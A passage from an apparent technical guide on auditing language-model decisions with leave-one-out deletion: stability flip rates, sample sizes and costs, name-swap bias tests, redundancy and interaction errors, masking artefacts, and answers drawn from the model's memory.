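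Two calls can also test a whole class of words. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) asked models to infer people's personality traits from their writing, then asked again after masking everything except function words, punctuation and words for emotions and thinking styles. In one test on students' introductions, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's extraversion labels and the students' questionnaire results fell from 0.226 to 0.062. The masked words had therefore contributed most of that correlation, though the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

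Leave-one-out is worth the extra model calls when the auditor doesn't know what to suspect. Testing every word might reveal that a screening model reacts to a hobby or postcode that nobody thought to check.

Theory also favours a direct test once the question is clear. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider an auditor who uses an explanation's scores to decide whether a model responds to a feature. The test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a model that does respond, and its specificity is its chance of clearing one that doesn't. For the methods their theorem covers, in the worst case,

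$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than random guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

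The theorem doesn't apply to LOO, which isn't complete because its scores need not add up to a particular total. It also doesn't apply to LIME or plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues tested those two methods and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. All three sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no better than guessing on images. They didn't test LOO, and its exemption from the theorem isn't evidence that it works.

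The proof also assumes features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values. Word deletion gives each feature only two values, present or absent, so the result doesn't directly apply to it, even for SHAP.

Their alternative is to define the task and query the model directly, which can take many calls when the question is broad. In their example, checking whether any small change to ten pixels affects an image model takes about 20,000 calls to reach a sensitivity above 90%. Testing a name swap takes two calls because the auditor specifies the exact change.

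Explanations may also be unreliable for finding faults that auditors don't already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants who hadn't been warned about possible irrelevant signals couldn't detect the problem using any of the study's three explanation methods.

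Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LOO nor text, but an audit that uses LOO on text would face part of the same difficulty. An explanation of an X-ray that has no tag gives little sign that the model relies on tags. Similarly, LOO can't give a high score to a school that appears in none of the sampled applications. The auditor therefore needs varied cases and should average each word's score over all the cases that contain it, instead of reading the explanations one by one.

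LOO and direct tests work well in sequence. An auditor could explain 200 applications with LOO, which takes 40,200 calls, and find that one hobby often ranks near the top. The auditor could then test that hobby directly by swapping it for another in 1,000 new applications, which takes 2,000 more calls. The test uses new applications because a search over thousands of words will turn up some high scores by chance.

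### Units and output score

The units the auditor deletes should match the kind of fault they are looking for. Sentences may be enough to check which facts in an application matter. To check names or schools, the auditor needs smaller units, but should treat "St Mary's College" as one unit because deleting only "College" would leave the school recognisable and make its score too low.

The output score should come from the configuration that the company will deploy, with the same prompt and reasoning setting. Young and Matthews found that the share of responses that gave a high opioid dose to the same reference patients ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

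### Cases and edits

The cases should be a random sample of realistic inputs, with extra examples of rare types that matter. A random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one example of a type that makes up 1% of inputs. Raising the chance to 95% takes 299 cases. These are minimums, because the auditor may not notice a fault from one example.

Comparisons between groups should use the same cases for each group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models to test whether names affected decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. On applications shared by both groups, rewording the instructions changed the ratings of Black applicants by 0.01 points on a five-point scale. A check that used different applications for each group had seemed to show a drop of 0.32 points.

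Edits are necessary only if the auditor wants to know whether explanations are stable. The auditor makes a small change to each text, such as a typo, computes a second LOO explanation, and checks whether the same word still ranks first. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it doesn't:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{top}(x_i) \neq \text{top}(\tilde{x}_i)\right]$$

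Here $x_i$ is the original text, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the edited text, and the bracket equals 1 if the top words differ and 0 if they match.

The edits should resemble what users do and should leave the right answer unchanged. Random deletion is a poor choice because it sometimes removes the top word, and the explanation then has to change however stable the model is. An edit that deletes 10% of the words will do this in about 10% of cases.

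### Six models and 64,800 comparisons

Zhang and colleagues published a complete example of a stability audit in the industry track of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They tested two encoders (BERT and RoBERTa), which process text in both directions, and four decoders (two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1), which process it only from left to right.

The texts came from three public datasets. SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews, AG News contains news items on four topics, and IMDB contains full film reviews. Zhang and colleagues took 200 texts from each and applied 18 edit settings, which come from six kinds of edit at three levels of severity:

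- swapping neighbouring characters
- deleting characters
- replacing words with synonyms
- deleting words
- shuffling nearby words
- translating the text into German and back

Severity is the share of characters or words that an edit changes (5%, 10% or 20%), except in back-translation. All six models received the same edited texts, so differences between models can't come from the edits. With 200 texts per dataset and 18 edits per text, each model has 3,600 comparisons per dataset, and the six models have 64,800 across all datasets.

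The number of calls is much larger because each comparison needs two LOO explanations. All 18 comparisons for a text share the original explanation, so each text needs 19 explanations. The table shows the estimated number of calls for one model, assuming average text lengths of 20, 40 and 230 words.

| Dataset | Explanations | Calls per explanation | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3,800 | 21 | 79,800 |
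| AG News | 3,800 | 41 | 155,800 |
| IMDB | 3,800 | 231 | 877,800 |
| All three | 11,400 | | 1,113,400 |

Auditing six models takes about 6.7 million calls, a third of what the 100,000-ticket system would make in a day. IMDB accounts for 79% of them. An auditor with a smaller budget could use fewer long texts but should keep some, because the encoders' flip rates were highest on IMDB.

Repeating the audit at the same lengths, with 100 tokens of instructions, would cost about $33 on one model priced at $0.10 per million input tokens. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because review lengths vary and the longest reviews use a disproportionate share of the tokens.

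### What the audit found

The table shows averages over the three datasets. The fourth column counts only cases where the edit left the predicted label unchanged. The last column measures the overlap between the five highest-ranked words before the edit and the five after it, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical sets.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate, same label | Labels unchanged | Top-five overlap |
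|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100.0% | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% | 0.894 |

The encoders' average flip rate was 0.470 and the decoders' was 0.125, which is 73% lower. The gap hardly changes when the predicted label stays the same, so changes in prediction don't account for the encoders' unstable explanations. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors objected to this instability in HR triage and financial compliance screening, where correcting a typo could change the reason given for a risk flag.

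The choice of LOO doesn't seem to explain the encoders' instability. On a subset of 180 cases with BERT and SST-2, LIME had a higher flip rate (0.744) than LOO (0.589). This comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and its figures aren't comparable with those in the table because it didn't use the full set of edits.

The results depend heavily on the kind of edit. Word deletion gave flip rates of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, while every rate for synonyms and back-translation was between 0.021 and 0.030. Word deletion removes about 12% of words on average across its three severities, so losing the top word could account for more than half of the decoders' 0.198. A different mix of edits would produce a different overall flip rate from the same models.

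Some edits may not have changed the text. The number of words to change is rounded down, so at 5% severity a text of fewer than 20 words stays the same. Many SST-2 texts are that short. An auditor should check for edited texts that are identical to the original and exclude them.

The auditor also needs a rule for matching words in the edited text to words in the original. Zhang and colleagues' formula identifies the top word by its position, but they don't explain how they match positions after words move. If the tenth word ranks first and an edit deletes the second word, the top word becomes the ninth, and comparing positions would count a flip even though the same word still ranks first. The safest rule is to record which original word each edited word came from.

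RoBERTa's result deserves particular caution. It kept its label in practically every case, even when an edit deleted a fifth of the words. The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa need further training before they can classify text, and Zhang and colleagues don't identify the trained versions or report their accuracy on the three datasets. A classifier with an untrained output layer could also give nearly every text the same label, and tiny, meaningless differences in probability would then decide which word ranked first. Zhang and colleagues do say that encoders met accuracy thresholds in their HR and compliance applications, so RoBERTa's output layer may have been trained, but publishing the accuracy figures for the three datasets would have settled the question.

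Even if the encoders were properly trained, the decoders' greater stability could come from their size rather than their architecture. The smallest decoder is 56 times the size of the larger encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Flip rates were also 44% lower for Llama 70B than for the 7–8-billion-parameter decoders, so size may explain much of the gap between encoders and decoders. A company choosing among these six models can still use the results, but it can't use them to predict how stable a large encoder or a very small decoder would be.

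### What the cost tiers measure

Zhang and colleagues turn these results into three tiers for choosing a model.

| Tier | Models | Flip rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and compliance | 70-billion-parameter decoder | 0.083 | 636 |
| Customer-facing | 7–8-billion-parameter decoders | 0.149 | 64 |
| Real-time information | Encoders | 0.470 | 1 |

The table compares the compute each model needs, using the ratios of model sizes noted earlier. It doesn't show how much compute an explanation adds to a decision, because the *n* + 1 calls cancel out when both models explain the same texts. Compared with a single BERT decision on a 200-word text, an explanation takes about 200 times as much compute with BERT, 12,900 times as much with a 7-billion-parameter model and 128,000 times as much with the 70-billion-parameter one.

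The distinction affects which model a company should choose. The company can avoid most of the cost of explanations by explaining only a sample of its decisions, but it pays the extra cost of a larger model on every decision. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to API bills, since providers set prices per token and often don't publish model sizes.

### Sizing a smaller audit

A company that has already chosen a model needs fewer than 18 edit settings. It could take 200 cases and make three edits to each, such as a typo, a change of word order and a rewording. That takes four explanations per case, one for the original and one for each edit, or 800 in all. At 200 words per case, each explanation takes 201 calls, so the total is 800 × 201 = 160,800 calls, less than 1% of what the ticket system makes in a day.

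The number of cases determines how precise the flip rate is. If a share *p* of *N* cases flips, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With a flip rate of 0.1 and 200 cases, this gives 0.1 ± 0.04. The table shows the interval for one kind of edit at that flip rate, but its calls and costs cover all three edits, with the earlier assumptions of 100 tokens of instructions, a one-token answer and no batch discount.

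| Cases | Calls | Interval | Cheap model ($0.10/$0.50) | Frontier model ($8/$40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40,200 | ±0.08 | $1 | $98 |
| 100 | 80,400 | ±0.06 | $2 | $196 |
| 200 | 160,800 | ±0.04 | $5 | $391 |
| 400 | 321,600 | ±0.03 | $10 | $782 |
| 1,000 | 804,000 | ±0.02 | $24 | $1,955 |

At these prices, choosing cases and checking edits will usually cost more than the calls. The calls for the 200-case audit take about 12 minutes at a limit of 13,000 a minute.

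The formula doesn't work when flips are very rare. If none of 200 cases flips, it gives an interval of zero width, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Several edits to one text provide less information than the same number of edits to different texts, because a text with two almost equally important words may flip under every edit. With *e* edits per text, the effective number of comparisons is

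$$\frac{Ne}{1+(e-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the results of different edits to the same text. Suppose that ρ is 0.3 and the overall flip rate is 0.1. Three edits to each of 200 texts give an interval of ±0.03 for the overall rate. Using almost the same number of calls for 18 edits to each of 42 texts widens it to ±0.05. More texts with fewer edits is usually the better plan.

Zhang and colleagues' published intervals appear to ignore this correlation. Their interval for BERT on IMDB, 0.574 to 0.607, is about as wide as 3,600 independent cases would produce, but there were only 200 texts. With ρ at 0.3, it would be more than twice as wide. The gap between encoders and decoders is large enough to remain after this correction, but some differences between decoders may not be, such as the one between the flip rates of Qwen 14B (0.146) and Llama 70B (0.102) on SST-2.

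Another experiment suggests that small samples can be enough for a different purpose, summarising a language model by which words in a fixed set of questions affect its answers. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted words from 500 questions and measured how the log probabilities of the possible answers changed for eight models in the Llama 2 family. They divided the questions into five separate sets of 100 and built new summaries from each. These summaries agreed closely across sets, with an average correlation of 0.988.

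This is good evidence that 100 texts can reveal broad differences in which words models respond to. However, the summaries combine many scores, so errors on individual questions can average out, whereas a flip rate depends on which word ranks first in each text. At 100 cases, a flip rate of 0.1 still has an interval of ±0.06. Agreement was also lower in a larger test by Wang and colleagues, which used gradients instead of word deletion. Distances between the 239 models tested had a correlation of 0.722 across two sets of 600 questions.

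### Running a pilot

A pilot on about 20 cases can reveal problems before the auditor pays for the full run. It should measure actual input lengths, the share of unusable responses, and how often repeated runs on the same input give different explanations.

That last check matters because a model can make different decisions on the same case. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each case. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, ranging from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Setting the temperature to zero removed the variation in three of four locally run models, but a hosted model's decisions still varied.

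For a stability audit, the auditor can compute two explanations of each unedited pilot case, which takes 8,040 calls for 20 cases of 200 words. If the top word differs between the two explanations in some cases, the auditor should repeat the check on all the cases in the main run, because 20 cases are too few to measure how often this happens. The auditor needs this rate as a baseline, since a flip rate of 0.1 after typos is not evidence that typos matter if the rate is also 0.1 without them. Repeating the check adds 40,200 calls to the 200-case audit.

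Direct tests need the same baseline, but the flip rate is a poor way to measure an effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no decision, changing the name produces an expected flip rate of

$$\frac{f_A + f_B}{2} + \delta^2$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the rates at which the decision changes between identical runs with each name, and δ is the difference in the probability of a "yes". Suppose a model accepts an application 90% of the time under one name and 80% under another. The decision would differ in 26% of pairs, but random variation alone would account for 25%. Squaring turns a difference of 10 percentage points into an increase of only one.

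The direction of the changes is more informative than the flip rate. Suppose swapping names in 200 applications changes 15 decisions, 12 of them in favour of the same group. The flip rate is 7.5%, below the agent's 8.7%. But if the name had no effect, each change would be equally likely to favour either group, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which needs only one call for each version of an application.

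The pilot should also count ties. Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost word when several share the highest score. If the model returns only text and no deletion changes the label, every word scores 0, so the first word ranks highest both before and after the edit. The flip rate is then 0, even though LOO has found no important word. The auditor should report these cases separately instead of counting them as stable.

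Finally, the auditor can plant a fault and check whether the audit finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings. Their analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. For a LOO audit, the auditor could temporarily instruct the model to mark down applicants from a particular school, then check whether the school's name ranks near the top of the LOO scores. Running this test on twenty 200-word applications takes 4,020 calls. If LOO misses such an obvious fault, it will probably miss subtler ones.

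### Setting the pass mark

The company should set the pass mark before the main run, so that the results can't influence it. Zhang and colleagues don't propose a maximum flip rate, and no single figure would suit every use. A higher flip rate is acceptable for highlighted words that help an employee read a ticket than for the reasons a bank gives a rejected applicant.

The rule should use the whole confidence interval. Suppose the maximum flip rate is 0.15 and the audit has 200 cases for each edit. With 20 flips, the interval is 0.06 to 0.14 and the model passes. With 42 flips, the interval is 0.15 to 0.27, with its lower end just above the maximum, and the model fails. With 26 flips, the interval is 0.08 to 0.18, which includes the maximum, so the auditor needs more cases. The company should decide in advance how many it will add, to limit the chance that a model passes by luck.

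Direct tests need a maximum acceptable difference. Failing to find a statistically significant difference isn't enough to pass, because a small test can miss a large effect. Young and Matthews found no significant differences in their first study, which used six cases, but couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. They give the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting as

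$$2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between paired outputs and *N* is the number of pairs. If name swaps change the probability of acceptance with a standard deviation of 0.2, a test of 200 applications can detect an average difference of about 4 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 3,100 applications, or 6,300 calls.

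The formula treats the pairs as independent, so several versions of one application shouldn't count as separate cases. In their second study, Young and Matthews averaged the results within each case before calculating intervals.

An explanation can pass a stability test and still be misleading, so the company should also set separate pass marks for accuracy and for any direct tests.

### Reporting the uncertainty

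The report should give a flip rate and an interval for each kind of edit, because the overall average depends on the proportion of each kind. To calculate an interval for the average, the auditor can draw 200 texts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average using all the edits of each drawn text. Repeating this several thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval that allows for the correlation between edits of the same text.

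The audit report should also state how many comparisons the auditor made. At a 5% significance level, 36 independent tests of effects that don't exist would produce about two false alarms on average. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance and corrected for the number of tests, and none remained significant. A LOO search involves far more comparisons, so the report should separate the words that the search suggested from those that a direct test on new cases confirmed.

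An audit result applies only to the configuration tested, so the report needs to include the exact model version, prompt, reasoning setting, provider and dates, along with the rules for ties and unusable responses. Young and Matthews saved the full request and response for nearly every call, so others can recalculate the results without querying the model again. This is especially useful for hosted models, which the provider may change or withdraw after the audit.

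## Errors that a larger query budget does not remove

More cases and repeated calls make an audit more precise, but they don't correct a misleading LOO score. An auditor can compute every score exactly and still miss the text that a decision depended on. One common reason is that LOO removes one unit at a time, while a decision often depends on several.

### Redundancy and joint need

Suppose a screening model marks down older applicants, and an application reveals the applicant's age twice, in a date of birth and in a graduation year. The model gives a 0.9 probability of rejection. If the auditor deletes the date of birth, the graduation year still reveals the age, so the probability stays at 0.9. Deleting only the graduation year has no effect either. Both units therefore score 0, even though deleting them together lowers the probability by 0.8, to 0.1.

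The opposite error occurs when a high probability requires both units. If deleting either or both lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, each unit scores 0.8. The scores add up to 1.6, twice the effect of deleting both. The table compares these cases with a pair whose effects are separate.

| | Both present | One removed | Both removed | LOO scores | Sum of scores | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
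| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Separate effects | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both are needed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The interaction between units *i* and *j* is the sum of their scores minus the effect of removing both:

$$I_{ij} = P(x) - P(x_{-i}) - P(x_{-j}) + P(x_{-ij})$$

It is −0.8 when either unit is enough, 0 when the effects are separate and 0.8 when the model needs both.

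Explanations can look absurd when a prediction depends on several words together. In "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from Kang and colleagues, methods that score words one at a time credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive. A person who sees "fails" highlighted as praise may conclude that the model is broken, even though it handled the phrase correctly.

The auditor can check for both problems with one extra call by deleting the whole application, keeping the instructions, and recording how far the probability falls. If every unit had a separate effect, the LOO scores would add up to this fall. A much smaller total suggests redundancy, and a much larger one suggests joint need. The check isn't conclusive, because the two errors can cancel out in a long text.

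Finding the units responsible takes more calls. A 200-word text has 19,900 pairs of words, so testing every pair takes about 100 times as many calls as LOO. With the ticket system's prompt and prices, that would cost about $48 per ticket on the frontier model and $0.60 on the cheap one. Testing pairs would still miss a fact that appears three times, and there are 1.3 million sets of three words to test. Pairs of sentences are more manageable, since a ten-sentence ticket has only 45.

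An auditor who suspects that a particular fact affects the output can test this in one call by deleting every mention of the fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of repeated evidence in long documents, measures what single deletions miss by counting the answers that stay correct when one copy of a fact is hidden but become wrong when every copy is hidden. Name swaps need the same care, because an application with a new name may still reveal the applicant's gender elsewhere, for example by mentioning a women's chess club.

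Benchmarks may make this problem look rarer than it is. *One Fact, Many Places* examined a filter that hides each part of a page in turn and keeps a test question if one part clearly matters. Of 145 questions, the filter kept 68% of those whose evidence appeared once and 37% of those whose evidence had a copy elsewhere. Methods that delete one unit at a time will do better on the questions that remain.

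Another option is to delete the top-ranked unit, recompute the scores, and repeat. This can reveal a word that becomes important only after another is deleted, an effect that Madsen and colleagues note LOO doesn't take into account. Ten rounds on a 200-word text take 1,956 calls. However, if two redundant words both score 0 at the start, ten rounds may not delete either of them. Madsen and colleagues also tested a beam search, which explores several orders of deletion at once.

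### Searching for combinations with SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX looks for combinations without testing each one. In every call it hides about half of the units, using patterns from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. If only a few combinations matter, SPEX identifies them from how the outputs vary across the patterns. A 200-word text takes between 20,000 and 30,000 calls, about as many as testing every pair, but SPEX can also find larger combinations, such as sets of five words, of which there are about 2.5 billion.

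In one test, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The right answer was not to pull the lever, but the model got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX attributed it to those two words acting together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original puzzle.

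ProxySPEX uses fewer calls by assuming that important combinations usually contain smaller important ones. Butler and colleagues checked this on film reviews and captioned images. When they removed one unit from an important combination, what remained was also important more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX hides random sets of units and fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs, each correcting the errors of those before it. It then extracts the important combinations from the trees. For 200 words, the tested budgets range from 3,100 to 12,200 calls, or 15 to 61 times as many as LOO.

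Kang and colleagues report that SPEX predicted the model's output on new, randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score each unit separately. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear model that gives each unit one coefficient. Neither result shows how much these methods improve on LOO.

SPEX can fail when many combinations matter, and ProxySPEX does worse when a large combination matters but its parts don't. At the budgets Butler and colleagues tested, SPEX often did no better than LASSO. An auditor would therefore do better to use either method only for a few decisions where the whole-text check suggests that LOO has missed something.

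### How often LOO misses the evidence

The *Jevidence* study shows how much these errors affect LOO on realistic documents. Cheng and colleagues looked into why their probe found human-marked evidence more often than LOO did. For each question they made two further passes through the model, one without any of the marked units and one with only those units. They used the results to sort the questions into four groups:

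- Deleting one marked unit lowers the probability of the answer by at least 0.05.
- Only deleting all the marked units together does so.
- Other units also contain the evidence.
- The model can answer without the document.

In the group where one marked unit was enough to move the probability, LOO trailed the probe by only 1.2 percentage points for Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 points for Gemma-4-31B-it. In the other groups, it trailed by 20 to 30 points for Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 points for Gemma-4-31B-it.

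Low leave-one-out (LOO) scores are correct when the model didn't need the document, but LOO can also give low scores to text the model did use if the same evidence appears more than once.

Random deletions partly solve this, because some of them remove every copy at once. ContextCite, a method similar to LIME, fits a linear model to the results of such deletions. With 128 deletions, it put marked evidence first on 86.4% of questions for Jeff-1.1-Large, compared with 78.4% for LOO. The gap was widest on reports of clinical trials, where Gemma-4-31B-it scored 81.0% with ContextCite and 38.5% with LOO. This may be because such reports often state a finding in both the abstract and the results section. A typical document had 36 units, so ContextCite used about three and a half times as many calls as LOO.

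### Unnatural inputs

Methods that delete more text find more redundancy, but they also give the model stranger inputs. A model's behaviour on a text with half its words missing may reveal little about how it treats complete texts. Removing a single word from a long text changes it much less, but can still leave a broken phrase such as "A slow but deeply film".

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes that deletion also shifts the positions of the remaining tokens and means the text has to be tokenized again. Its method avoids both effects by leaving the text intact and stopping the model from attending to the chosen token, which requires access to the model's internals.

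Masking keeps the text the same length by putting a special token in the gap, but researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that a mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), masking works for the model in that paper because it learned to fill in masked tokens throughout its training. Ordinary language models are trained to predict the next token, not to treat any token as missing information.

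The second argument is more convincing for the commercial models that most auditors face, since a mask token is just an unfamiliar string to a model that never trained on it. Madsen and colleagues point out that even BERT-style models usually train with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, and may lose the ability to handle masks when they are fine-tuned as classifiers. To address this, they mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of the fine-tuning examples. They then use a statistical test to check whether the model's internal values on masked texts look normal.

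An older remedy is to remove the important words from the training data and retrain the model. The shortened texts then resemble the training data, but retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different model from the one under audit.

Replacement puts another word in the gap, so the text can stay grammatical. The result depends on the word chosen, which Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, address by averaging over every possible replacement. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score of the token in position *i* is

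$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p_{i \to v})\,P(v \mid p_{-i})}$$

where $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in that position, and $P(v \mid p_{-i})$ is how likely $v$ is given the rest of the prompt. A high score means that the response is much more likely with the actual token than with a typical alternative. In full, the sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a 200-token prompt would need 20 million evaluations, so an auditor would have to settle for a few likely replacements. The method also needs log probabilities.

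Deleting text and replacing it can lead to different conclusions about whether an explanation is faithful. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations both by deleting text and by replacing it with retrieved text. On full-length film reviews, the score for Llama 3.2 was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. On a task with short texts, deletion gave the higher score, by up to 44 percentage points. *ICE* suggests that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. LOO does far less damage to a long review, so these score differences probably overstate the problem for LOO.

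An auditor can check the most important scores by replacing the words instead of deleting them. For the film review, they could replace "moving" with several neutral words and average the resulting probabilities of "positive". If the average stays near 0.8 instead of falling to 0.31, most of the original score came from the phrase being broken by the deletion. Testing the top three words with five replacements each takes 15 calls.

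### When the model already knows the answer

A unit can also score near zero because the model learned the same information in training. If a manual correctly describes a programming function that the model already knows, deleting the passage won't change the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) use this example in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* to argue that a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it.

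Researchers fine-tuned three open models on cybersecurity documents and compared explanations from before and after. Each of 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents the models hadn't seen. The researchers tested four explanation methods, including AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.34 to 0.56. The researchers also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the models had learned from, but the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

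Trinh and colleagues treat the change in rankings as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its importance. For an audit, the change may be correct, because an auditor wants to know what this particular model depends on, and a model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage containing it.

A better test is to replace the fact with a false one. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed values such as dates in retrieved passages and asked the model the question again. If the model gave the false date, it had used the passage, and if it gave the original date, it had relied on memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the rate rose with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest.

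LOO scores identified these claims poorly, reaching only 0.54 to 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues explain that deletion removes the support for every possible answer at once, whereas with a false value the model must follow either the passage or its memory.

The false value has to replace every copy of the true one. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Changing the titles too roughly halved the measured rates. The false value must also be plausible. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away.

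Asking the question without the document is a simpler test, but it shows only whether the model can answer from memory. Qwen 2.5 7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

### Stable explanations can be wrong

An explanation can have any of these errors and still be stable. In the application that reveals the applicant's age twice, both dates score 0 before and after someone corrects a typo. If "warehouse" ranks first both times with a score of 0.03, the flip rate is 0 and the explanation passes the stability test, even though the model rejects the applicant because of age.

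Trinh and colleagues found the same mismatch in practice. For Llama 3 8B, TokenShapley gave the most consistent rankings but was the worst at putting the most useful passage first. They warn that a method can be consistent because it makes the same errors each time.

A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If a typo makes the model rely on a different word, the explanation should change. Madsen and colleagues raise this objection to a test that compares explanations of the same text in several languages, since a model may not treat the languages alike. The encoders' high flip rates in Workday's audit could likewise reflect real changes in what those models relied on.

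The auditor can investigate a flip without further calls by comparing the old top word's score before and after the edit. If the score fell from 0.40 to 0.05, the effect of removing the word has changed. If it fell from 0.21 to 0.20 and another word now scores 0.22, the flip shows only that the two words were almost tied.

Testing faithfulness takes different calls. Trinh and colleagues measure accuracy with the full context ($A_{\text{full}}$), with no context ($A_{\text{none}}$), with only the top-ranked passages ($A_{\text{top}}$) and with everything except those passages ($A_{\text{rest}}$). They then calculate

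$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

For Qwen3 32B, the passage that AttriBoT ranked first had a sufficiency of 0.56 but a necessity of 0.07. The passage alone provided more than half of the benefit of the full context, but removing it reduced that benefit very little because other passages could supply the same information.

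For a single decision, an auditor can use probabilities instead of accuracy. LOO has already made the calls for the full text and the text without its top unit, so the test adds two calls per case, or 400 for a 200-case audit. The call that keeps only the top unit is the more informative one. LOO always does well on a test that deletes one unit, because its top unit is the one whose deletion lowers the probability most.

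### What a LOO score does answer

A defender of LOO can reply that none of these problems makes a score wrong, because the score measures only how much the output changes when one unit is removed and everything else stays the same. For a deterministic model, that measurement is exact. Removing the date of birth alone has no effect while the graduation year is present, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the model ignores age.

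The findings of Abbas and colleagues support this reply. The researchers note that none of the methods they compared was designed to show where a claim came from, so a poor result on that task doesn't mean that LOO fails at the task it was designed for.

An exact LOO result is useful only if someone needs to know it. A rejected applicant might ask whether the company would still have rejected them if they had left out one job, and deleting that entry produces an application they could have sent. But nobody needs to know how a model would classify "A slow but deeply film", which is what remains after deleting one word from a sentence. Auditors can make LOO more useful by choosing units that a writer could plausibly have left out, even if these are larger than a word.

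An audit report can also overstate what LOO shows. If removing the graduation year alone did not change the decision, the report can say so, but claiming that the graduation year played no part requires at least one more call, with both the graduation year and the date of birth removed.

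## Choosing which live decisions to audit

After launch, a company can explain some of its decisions without explaining all of them. If it stored the original outputs, each explanation adds *n* calls, so explaining a fraction *f* of decisions multiplies the total number of calls by

$$1 + fn$$

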